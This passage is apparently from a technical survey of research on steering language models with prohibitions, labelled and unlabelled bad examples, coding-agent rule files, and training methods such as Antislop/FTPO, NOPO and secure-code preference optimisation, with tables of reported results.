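Prohibitions worked much better in a task that gives the model more freedom in what to write. In the game Taboo, a player describes a word without using five related words, and others try to guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, and asked for descriptions of at most 30 words.

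Only 34.0% of Gemma's descriptions followed the rules of the game when the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, compared with 91.2% when the prompt listed them. Candussio and colleagues also tried two ways of blocking the words as the model writes. One sets the logits of all matching tokens to minus infinity from the start. The other lets the model finish a word, then goes back and chooses again if the word is forbidden. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules.

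| Model | List in the prompt | Blocked from the start | Checked word by word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

A description also broke the rules if it contained the word that players have to guess. This caused nearly all the remaining failures with blocking, and the prompt had not told the models to avoid that word. Some of the probability that blocking removed went to a different mistake, as also happens when training against a bad token.

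In a third method, Candussio and colleagues edited Gemma's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into more interpretable features, to find the feature most active for each forbidden word. They then pushed the activations away from those features, without naming the words in the prompt. With this method, 55.7% of the descriptions followed the rules, far fewer than with a plain list. This agrees with the earlier result that prompts suppress concepts better than steering vectors do.

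However, the list made Gemma's descriptions worse clues. Candussio and colleagues showed each description to Gemma again and checked whether the right word was among its ten most likely guesses. It was for about 22 of the 194 cards when the prompt listed the forbidden words, 33 when software checked each word, and 41 when activations were edited. They suspect that a model with a list of banned words becomes too cautious and writes vaguer descriptions. An assistant with a long list of things to avoid could also become too cautious and vague, and a count of errors alone wouldn't reveal it.

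### Mistakes that nobody has marked

Old mistakes often remain in a conversation as part of the model's prompt. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied how such mistakes affect later answers in *Pigeonholing*. They planted a wrong answer either as the user's suggestion ("I think the correct answer is...") or as the model's own earlier reply, which they sometimes repeated several times. Nobody in the conversation said that the answer was wrong.

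On average, five wrong replies lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 36% on programming problems and 37% on questions about shapes. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 45% and 39%, respectively. Each model had already failed the programming problems once, so these problems aren't typical of everyday requests.

Much of the damage came from copying. Nam and colleagues gave seven smaller models hard science questions with four options and planted replies that chose a random wrong one. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would match the planted one a third of the time. After two planted replies, 45% to 87% of the models' wrong answers matched it, and after ten, 75% to 99% did. Repetition also lowered accuracy, which fell in three small models across six tests by 10% to 42% after one planted reply and by 24% to 62% after five.

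The models also copied correct answers. Given five copies of a correct program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an identical program in all 50 attempts for three of five problems. The copying therefore seems to come from the repetition, whether or not the repeated text contains an error.

Reinforcement learning on conversations with planted mistakes made three small models more resistant to such mistakes. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy was 43% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning when the planted mistakes were attributed to the model, and 60% higher when they were attributed to the user. This training didn't reliably help models correct mistakes they had actually made over several attempts.

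These experiments show the risk of including errors in a prompt without labeling them as errors. They don't test negative examples in the usual sense, which come with a label. A user who pastes a faulty calendar call into the chat and asks for another try should say that the call is wrong, or start a new conversation without it.

### Bad examples with a label

Gao and Das found that labelled bad examples could improve a prompt. In their clearest test, a model had to write a sentence that contained five given words. The bad examples were sentences in which the model had left out a word. They compared a prompt containing two good examples with one of similar length containing a good and a bad answer to the same request. In another version, the model first analysed how the good and bad answers differed. The table gives the percentage of new sentences that contained all five words.

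| Model | No examples | Two good | One good, one bad | One good, one bad, with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 78.0 | 81.0 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |

Adding a bad example helped all three models more than adding a second good one. Gao and Das didn't have the models analyse two good examples, so part of the gain in the last column may come from reasoning about the task rather than from the bad example. The models are now several generations old, and a current one would probably make few of these errors even without examples.

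*Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result with GPT-3.5 Turbo on reasoning problems. One prompt contained a right answer and a wrong answer to problems similar to the new one, and told the model to learn from the right answer and avoid the mistakes in the wrong one. Another contained two right answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

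| Test | No examples | Two right answers | One right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 85.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 78.3 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 77.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.6 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 66.1 | 63.1 | 61.8 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 41.8 | 67.7 | 67.7 |

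The wrong answer never helped the model more than a second right answer did, and it made the model worse on four of the seven tests. The model did better with no examples on six of the seven.

The success in the paper's title comes from a method that never shows the model a wrong answer. For each new problem, software finds a similar problem that the model got wrong, then finds one similar to the failed problem that the model got right, and puts the right answer to that last problem in the prompt. Accuracy with one example found this way and one ordinary example was at most 2.1 points higher than with two randomly chosen right answers, and it was slightly lower on CommonsenseQA. So failures may help a developer choose good examples, but the benefit over random ones was small.

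### When does a bad example help?

A likely reason the results differ is that only Gao and Das showed the model a correction next to each error. They paired good and bad answers to the same request, so the model could compare them, much as Winston's program compared an arch with a near miss. Liang and colleagues sorted problems by whether the model had solved them, so the model never saw a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. Other differences between the studies could also matter, and neither study isolated the effect of the correction. Still, a developer who wants to show a bad call can easily put the correct call beside it.

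The error should also be one that the model is likely to make. Gao and Das found that bad examples taken from the model's own replies worked about as well as low-rated replies by people, and sometimes better. They point out that people often get low ratings for rudeness or self-promotion, which are rare faults in a language model. Rana's results suggest the same for prohibitions, which helped most with words the model would otherwise have used. None of these experiments varied the number of edits between a good and a bad answer, so they don't show whether a near miss that differs in one detail works better in a prompt than a cruder mistake.

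Stronger models seem to make better use of warnings. In the five-word test, a prompt containing a bad example with analysis led to fewer errors than one with two good examples, by a quarter for GPT-3, a third for ChatGPT and 43% for GPT-4. In the Taboo study, gpt-oss-20b followed the list in 97% of cases with reasoning and 72% without. In the "pink elephant" study, GPT-4 followed a prohibition that two smaller models did not follow.

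Stronger models have less of an advantage when mistakes are unmarked. Nam and colleagues found large drops in accuracy in models much stronger than GPT-4. In the smaller models, accuracy on a question before the planted mistake barely predicted accuracy after it, so a model that can answer a question correctly can still follow a wrong answer in the conversation.

### Do prohibitions help coding agents?

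A coding agent is a model that can read and edit files, run programs and work through a task in many steps. At the start of each session, many agents load a rule file, which is a text file of standing instructions such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A rule file can contain an error checklist, but it usually also describes the project and its tools.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tested rule files with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. For each report, the agent has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. They kept 58 tasks that the agent had solved once or twice in three tries without rules, because rules could make a visible difference on those tasks.

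The agent solved 50.0% of these tasks without rules and between 56.9% and 63.8% with each of seven sets of rules. Carefully chosen rules and randomly chosen ones both scored 63.8%, and rules for the wrong kind of programming did about as well as rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the presence of rules matters more than their content, perhaps because any rules make the agent more careful.

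The improvement is doubtful. No single set of rules was significantly better than none, so the only evidence for it is that all seven sets scored higher. But all seven comparisons used the same single run without rules. In the next experiment, three runs without rules averaged 60.3% on the same tasks, which matches or beats five of the seven sets, so the first run may have scored low by chance.

To find out which rules mattered, Zhang and colleagues took a set of 18 and removed them one at a time, using 35 of the tasks. These three made the agent worse when they were missing:

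- "Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features" (7 fewer tasks solved)
- "Do not install new dependencies unless absolutely necessary" (3 fewer)
- "Do not modify files unrelated to the issue" (2 fewer)

All three are prohibitions. The agent did better without four positive instructions, which told it to read the test files, follow the existing code style, handle edge cases and preserve backward compatibility. The other 11 rules, including two prohibitions, made little difference.

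The pattern is striking, but the evidence for it is weak. Only the rule about refactoring had a significant effect on its own, and that effect wouldn't remain significant after a strict correction for 18 tests. Zhang and colleagues counted a rule as helpful or harmful if removing it changed the success rate by more than 5 points. With a threshold of 10 points, the pattern is no longer significant. The tasks also reward the small, targeted fixes that the three prohibitions encourage. On a task that needs a wide redesign, "do not refactor unrelated code" might well be harmful.

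The prohibitions did not help on their own either, although *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes them as the only standalone rules that improved performance. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent one rule at a time on 17 tasks that it usually solved. With only the rule about dependencies, it failed four, as many as with any other rule. Normal variation would cause about two failures, so this result could be chance. Still, the test means the case for prohibitions applies to lines within a larger set of rules.

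Rules also affected one another. Zhang and colleagues tested five pairs, and in one, a rule that lowered the success rate by 17 points on its own did no harm when a second rule was present. Testing each line of a checklist separately may therefore give misleading results about the whole list.

### Agents follow the rules but don't solve more tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whole rule files on four combinations of agent and model. For 300 tasks based on bug reports, from SWE-bench Lite, the models wrote the rule files. The study also collected 138 new tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written their own rule files.

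Files written by models lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models'.

The agents generally followed the rule files, so disobedience doesn't explain the lack of improvement. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. With rule files, the agents also ran more tests, searched more files and wrote longer reasoning, but on these tasks the extra work rarely turned a failure into a success.

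Files written by models raised the cost per task by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. A cost comparison that counts only the tokens in a checklist would miss most of the work an agent does because of the list. This doesn't favour fine-tuning, however, because an agent trained to run more tests would also take more steps.

Gloaguen and colleagues measured only whether the fixes passed tests, so a rule such as "never store passwords in plain text" could be worth having even if it doesn't raise the success rate. The researchers recommend limiting rule files to instructions that the agent can't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions.

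### Does a longer list weaken each rule?

Guides for developers often recommend short rule files with the most important rules at the top. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested this advice in 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One rule told the agent to begin every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The agent never wrote this comment without the rule, so every instance must have come from the file.

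| Length of file | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
| 500 lines | 64.0% |

The differences between the files are small enough to be due to chance, and the shortest file did worst. In a 250-line file, moving the rule from the top to the bottom lowered compliance from 67.7% to 61.8%, but the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Adding a second file with a contradictory rule made no difference. The experiment could have missed effects of a few percentage points, but it gives little reason to spend hours trimming or rearranging a file.

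The task mattered much more. Compliance was 71% when the agent built a new page and 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell during a session, with each further function reducing the odds by 5.6% on average. An agent that complied 80% of the time at first would comply about 69% of the time ten functions later. McMillan noticed this trend only while analysing the data. The decline wasn't steady, and much of it came within the first three or four functions.

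About a third of the functions did not follow even this trivial rule. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents follow instructions well, but they used a looser measure. They checked whether agents used a tool more often when a file mentioned it, while McMillan checked every place where the rule applied. An agent can do well on the looser measure and still break a rule many times, so the two results are compatible.

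Adding more rules didn't reduce success in Zhang and colleagues' tests either. They gave the agent random sets of 1 to 50 rules, and its average success rate stayed between 59% and 67% at every set size. It solved 66.7% of the tasks with 50 rules, compared with 60.3% with none. The choice of rules mattered more than the number. With one rule, the success rate varied by up to 17 points depending on the rule.

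Neither experiment shows how many rules an agent can obey at once. McMillan tracked one rule among many lines, and Zhang and colleagues counted solved tasks without checking whether the agent obeyed each rule. A list of 50 errors might leave the success rate unchanged while the agent ignores half of the list.

McMillan's rule was also a requirement, and models may be less likely to keep following prohibitions. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that three of four models broke formatting prohibitions more often as a conversation grew longer but kept following requirements.

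When a program can detect the error, a developer doesn't have to rely on the prompt alone. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a system that turned a project's written instructions into automatic checks and raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. A check for missing parameters would be easy to write for the calendar assistant, because the tool description already lists the required ones.

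## Experiments that train a model away from bad outputs

Researchers have trained models to avoid wrong answers, overused phrases and insecure code, often with large gains. The same training can ruin a model's writing, so they have put much of their work into limiting the damage.

### Two adapters and a subtraction

Hamdan and Yuret trained their two adapters, the first on right answers and the second on wrong ones, by ordinary SFT. The second adapter therefore made wrong answers more likely. To choose an answer $y$ to a question $x$, their method, Likra, compares the two:

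$$\text{score}(y) = \log p_+(y \mid x) - \log p_-(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_+$ is the probability under the first adapter and $p_-$ the probability under the second. Suppose the first adapter assigns a log-probability of −2.0 to a calendar call without a date and −2.5 to the complete call. Used alone, it would favor the call without a date. If the second adapter assigns the same two calls −1.0 and −4.0, their scores are −1.0 and 1.5, so the complete call has the higher score.

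They tested the method on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60 | 66 | 81 |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83 | 85 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 64 | 64 | 81 |
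| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 85 | 84 | 96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52 | 55 | 73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73 | 73 | 91 |

The HellaSwag gains may be partly an artefact. A language model wrote the wrong endings in that test, so the second adapter could have learned to recognise machine-written text.

On ARC, most of the improvement came between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points with only eight more training steps, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one point. Mistral-7B can't have learned much science from so few wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that the training made it usable. The right answers hardly mattered, since Likra did about as well with the untrained model in place of the first adapter.

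Plausible wrong answers helped most, bringing Mistral-7B to 81%. When the second adapter had learned from unrelated HellaSwag endings instead, the model still reached about 70%. That is 4 points more than with right answers alone, perhaps because the subtraction cancels out differences in how common the phrases are. The rest of the gain depended on more relevant mistakes. Training on right answers had made those answers more likely but had barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, and the second adapter compensated for this.

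Likra only ranks answers it is given and can't readily write text, so it wouldn't fix a calendar assistant by itself. A developer could have the assistant write several calls and use Likra to choose one, but Hamdan and Yuret didn't test this.

### Finding the phrases a model overuses

For a model that has to write, the best-documented experiment is about style. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, tried to remove "slop", the words and phrases that make text recognisable as the work of a language model. Their error list comes from counting. They have a model write 2,000 pieces from creative writing prompts posted on Reddit, then compute a ratio for each word or phrase $p$:

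$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

The two $f$ terms are the frequencies of $p$ in the model's text and in human text. For single words, the human frequencies come from a published word list. For phrases of two or three words, they come from stories on Reddit and old books from Project Gutenberg, without common words such as "the".

Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as human writers did, and the phrase "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often. Such ratios can exaggerate a problem, because a name that people almost never use gets a huge ratio after appearing only a few times in a model's text. But some phrases are also frequent in absolute terms. One Mistral model produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts.

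Some entries on the list carry over between models. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the 67 models that Paech and colleagues compared. Other entries are specific to a family of models, and a list made from fiction won't suit business letters, so a developer has to repeat the count for each model and type of writing. This takes little effort because software does it all. Paech and colleagues still advise having a person check the list, since it could suppress a dialect or a minority style.

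### Backing up and trying again

The simplest way to ban a word is to ban its first token, but this may block many other words too. If the model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" blocks every word that starts with that token. With 8,000 banned patterns, this method reduced Gemma's writing quality from about 68 to 28 out of 100.

The Antislop sampler works like the word-by-word check in the Taboo study, but it covers whole phrases and its bans can be weaker or stronger. When it goes back to the first token of a banned phrase, that token's new probability is

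$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the ban, from 0 for none to 1 for an effectively complete one. Before choosing, the sampler discards tokens that are far less likely than the best candidate.

Weaker bans let a phrase through when the alternatives are much less likely. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestries and the model writes "The art of Tapestry", where "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "Mural", had 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "Mural". If the sampler discards candidates with less than a tenth of the best one's probability, only "Tapestry" is left, so the sampler accepts it and ignores the violation from then on.

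At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase without lowering writing quality. But backing up wastes work, which cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. These figures are a worst case, because few developers would ban so many patterns and a better implementation would be faster.

### Training on a single token

Final-token preference optimisation (FTPO) trains the same bans into the model's weights. Each time the sampler backs up, it records the text so far, the token that began the banned phrase and several alternatives that would have fitted. If the text is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the alternatives might be "Nadia" and "Freya". Training covers only this position, so no shared later tokens can cause likelihood displacement.

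With $z_r$ as the logit of the rejected token and $z_c$ as the logit of an alternative, the first part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,m - (z_c - z_r)}\bigr)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

The weight $w_c$ is $(m - (z_c - z_r))/m$, clipped to between 0 and 1. The margin $m$ is the lead that each alternative should have, which is 2 by default. If "Elara" has a logit of 5, "Nadia" 4 and "Freya" 6, the weights are 1 for "Nadia" and 0.5 for "Freya". Training therefore concentrates on the alternative with the lower logit, and this part of the loss has no effect once both alternatives lead "Elara" by at least 2.

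Two penalties then keep the logits close to those of the original model:

$$L_{\text{FTPO}} = L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} \max\bigl(|z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\, 0\bigr)^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{|N|} \sum_{j \in N} \bigl(z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}\bigr)^2$$

$T$ contains the rejected token and its alternatives, $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary, and $z_j^{\text{ref}}$ is the original logit of token $j$. The logits of tokens in $T$ can move by up to $\tau$ without penalty, while any change to the other logits is penalized. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties. The last term counteracts the effect in the earlier three-token example, where a gradient step against one token also changed the logits of the others.

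Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with FTPO and with DPO on the same data, except that DPO used only one alternative per example. GPT-5 graded short pieces for writing quality and Claude Sonnet 4 graded long stories. The variety score measures how rarely the model reuses words and phrases, and the untrained model's score is set to 100.

| Training | Patterns on the list | Removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety |
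|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO was clearly better on every measure here, but it had side effects. With 2,000 patterns, Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9%, though oddly it didn't fall with 8,000.

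DPO also trained on a single token, so shared later tokens can't explain the loss of quality. Paech and colleagues attribute it to DPO continuing to push the two logits apart after the alternative's is already higher. Raising DPO's $\beta$ to 1.0, which ties the model more tightly to the original, almost eliminated the loss, but DPO then removed only 75% of the phrases on a list of 1,000, compared with 94% for FTPO.

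The results for other models are less complete. FTPO removed 89% of the listed phrases from Mistral-Small's writing but 66% from Llama-3.3-70B's. The Llama model tended to become repetitive, so Paech and colleagues trained only the matrix $W$. They didn't run DPO on either model. The improvement carried over to a second set of writing prompts, but no human readers judged the text.

*Antislop* does not test a plain instruction to avoid the phrases. Paech and colleagues say such instructions have limited effect and may backfire, citing the "pink elephant" study. But that study tested one forbidden topic at a time on older models, and Boggia's one-line instruction cut a different overused pattern by about 70%. *Antislop* therefore shows that FTPO is better than DPO for this task, but not that either is better than a prompt. A prompt listing thousands of phrases would be long and expensive, but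 one listing the worst 20 might be enough.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own outputs during training, and the reward for each output determines whether training makes it more or less likely. Zhu and colleagues used this to separate the effects of training on right and wrong answers. Their models wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and software checked the answers. One version of the training used only the right answers, and another used only the wrong ones.

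They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The table gives averages in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a standard method that uses both kinds of answer and compares each answer with the others for the same problem.

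| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone improved first-attempt accuracy nearly as much as GRPO did. It also preserved the variety of the model's solutions. Training on right answers alone reduced that variety, and the model could no longer solve some problems that it had previously solved within 256 attempts. The differences on AIME are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 is just two problems.

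Part of the explanation is that this training has little effect on choices the model is confident about. It lowers the logit of a token with probability $p$ in a wrong answer in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so ordinary grammar in a wrong answer hardly changes. The training also uses only mistakes the model has just made, so it stops penalizing a mistake once the model no longer makes it, while training on a fixed file of old bad outputs would continue to penalize it.

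The safeguard isn't completely reliable. After hundreds of training steps on wrong answers alone, performance declined noticeably. Including right answers at a tenth of their normal weight prevented this. The study also tested only two Qwen models, both with strong mathematical ability, and a weaker model may have fewer good alternatives to its wrong answers.

### Checks that can only find failures

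An error checklist can usually show that an output is wrong, but not that it is right. For example, a check for required parameters rejects a calendar call with no date but accepts one with the wrong date. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces NOPO, a training method for such checks. In one of the paper's cases, the check runs a program on a few public tests. Between 21% and 65% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed these tests were still wrong, depending on the problem set, so rewarding every program that passes would reward many mistakes.

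NOPO trains only on the failures. With $r(y)$ as the log-ratio from the DPO formula, the loss for a failed output is

$$L(y) = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta r(y)}\bigr)$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the output's log-probability starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the output becomes less likely. NOPO multiplies this loss by the share of the model's 16 attempts at the problem that passed. If 8 fail, each failure gets a weight of 0.5, for a total of 4. If 12 fail, each gets 0.25, for a total of 3. If all 16 fail, the method skips the problem, because nothing indicates where the probability should go. This weighting raised the average score on three new sets of programming problems from 38.5% to 41.4%.

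The benefit depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. The table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved, as judged by a full set of tests. The third row is for the method of Zhu and colleagues that gives passing outputs a tenth of the normal weight.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
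| Passes at one-tenth weight | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

With one attempt, GRPO was far ahead and NOPO was little better than no training. On another set, LiveCodeBench, NOPO scored slightly below the untrained model on one attempt. Xu and colleagues emphasise the results for 16 or more attempts, but a calendar assistant normally gets one. Penalties alone are much better suited to a coding agent that can test several drafts.

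Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems in these experiments, though the training never used the full tests. The gains carried over to three other problem sets. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained on CodeContests solved an average of 29.5% of these problems, compared with 23.7% before training and 23.3% when trained with GRPO instead.

The checks also have to catch most of the failures. When the model checked its own answers to a set of mathematics problems, it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, and NOPO had almost no advantage over GRPO. Long runs can also become unstable, with the model's choices growing increasingly random. Xu and colleagues watched for this and used the last version saved before it happened, so their scores depend on stopping in time.

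### Insecure code

Security researchers maintain a long error checklist called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of mistakes that make software vulnerable, such as passing a user's text straight into a database command. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, Hasan and colleagues (2025) took 534 security issues from the CWE and from the manuals of two code-checking programs. They had GPT-4o write an insecure program for a task, a corrected version and an explanation. The checking programs found problems in 37% of the corrected versions, and in 13% after GPT-4o revised its work once.

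The result was about 10,000 pairs, most of them near misses. A secure and an insecure program often differ in only a few tokens, so an ordinary preference loss mostly compares text that is the same in both. Hasan and colleagues' method, localized preference optimization (LPO), compares only the tokens that differ:

$$L_{\text{LPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)] - \gamma\bigr) - \alpha\, u(y_w)$$

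Here $s$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens that differ, divided by the length of the program, and $\gamma$ is the target for the gap. The last term is ordinary SFT on the remaining tokens of the good program, with a small weight $\alpha$. The table shows the results for StarCoder2-7B, an open coding model.

| Training | Programs with a security problem | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
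| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| SFT on secure programs | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| DPO | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |

DPO trained on the bad programs but did no better than SFT, which didn't use them. LPO trained on the same pairs as DPO and cut the remaining problems by nearly two thirds. It also worked well on types of weakness it hadn't seen in training. When Hasan and colleagues removed every type that appears in the tests from the training data, the problem rate rose only to 16.6%. The side effects varied by model. Mistral-7B solved 37.1% of the coding tasks after SFT but 28.7% after LPO.

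Hasan and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pay attention to security. GPT-4o still wrote insecure programs in 53% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 47%, although they solved more than twice as many coding tasks. This is a poor test of a checklist, since the prompts contained a general reminder rather than the 534 issues, and both models are now old.

A program can also be secure because it does nothing useful. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, therefore counted only programs that both worked and passed a security check. Their method, SecVecCoder, resembles Likra but subtracts weights instead of scores, so the resulting model can write code. They trained one adapter towards secure code and another towards insecure code, then combined them with the original weights:

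$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{sec}} - \theta\, \tau_{\text{insec}}$$

The two $\tau$ terms are the changes each adapter makes, and $\theta$ sets how strongly to subtract the insecure one. Suppose the secure adapter's change is $a + d$ and the insecure one's is $a - d$, where $a$ is what both learned about writing code. The result is $W_{\text{base}} + (1-\theta)\,a + (1+\theta)\,d$. Wang and colleagues chose $\theta = 1.5$, which strengthens the security difference $d$ but also removes some of the shared skill $a$.

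The method works best when the adapters have little in common. With SFT, the two adapters changed 96% of the weights of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same direction, because both had mostly learned the same coding task. With LPO, the figure was 17%, and the combined models were much better.

Across six models, SecVecCoder raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 2 to 36 percentage points, using only 803 pairs. The test had 17 programming tasks, so each task counts for almost 6 points, and Wang and colleagues chose $\theta$ by looking at results on the same tasks. On the 12 tasks with types of weakness absent from training, which are a fairer test, the gains ranged from 2 to 39 points.

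*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same focus on individual tokens to reinforcement learning, using repairs of real vulnerabilities.

### Convincing mistakes

The code results suggest that near misses are useful only if the training concentrates on what makes them wrong. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested mistakes that are convincing in a broader sense. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write mathematical solutions that look sound but end in a wrong answer. They then paired these with right answers and ran DPO on three models that had already had reinforcement learning. The table gives the average score on seven tests. (The paper's own averages are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

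| Model | Before DPO | DPO with ordinary wrong answers | DPO with convincing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

The gains from convincing mistakes are small enough to be chance. The harm from ordinary mistakes is more notable, especially the drop of more than 4 points for the smallest model. Any solution with the wrong result counted as an ordinary mistake, and these are the easiest bad outputs to collect.

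*ProSec* (2024) describes a way to collect a coding model's own mistakes. The model writes insecure programs in response to requests that invite them, then repairs them. A checking program confirms the repairs.

### An alternative for each penalty

*RLVP* (2026) reports an experiment with an agent that issues commands. Training rewarded the agent for finishing its task and penalised destructive actions. Compared with training on the outcome alone, the penalty cut destructive actions to a sixth over five runs. The agent also issued more productive commands than before, so the drop didn't come only from doing less.

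The paper recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for the action that follows the rule, and making sure the agent can find that action early in training. The penalty should apply to something concrete that software can check, not to a lack of progress. In the calendar example, training could penalise a call that omits the date and give credit for one that copies the date from the request.

FTPO has a similar safeguard. In the settings that Paech and colleagues published for Gemma, the software discards any training example with fewer than four alternatives to the banned token. DPO pushes the model towards a single replacement in each example, which may be one reason the DPO-trained model's writing became less varied.

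### How hard to push

Paech and colleagues also loosened and tightened FTPO's limits to see what they do. Without any training, Gemma's writing quality was 67.8.

| Setting | Phrases removed | Writing quality | Average change in the rejected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 85% | 67.9 | −3.9 |
| Margin of 16 instead of 2 | 98% | 19.6 | −7.0 |
| No penalty on the rejected token and its alternatives | 95% | 39.7 | −8.3 |
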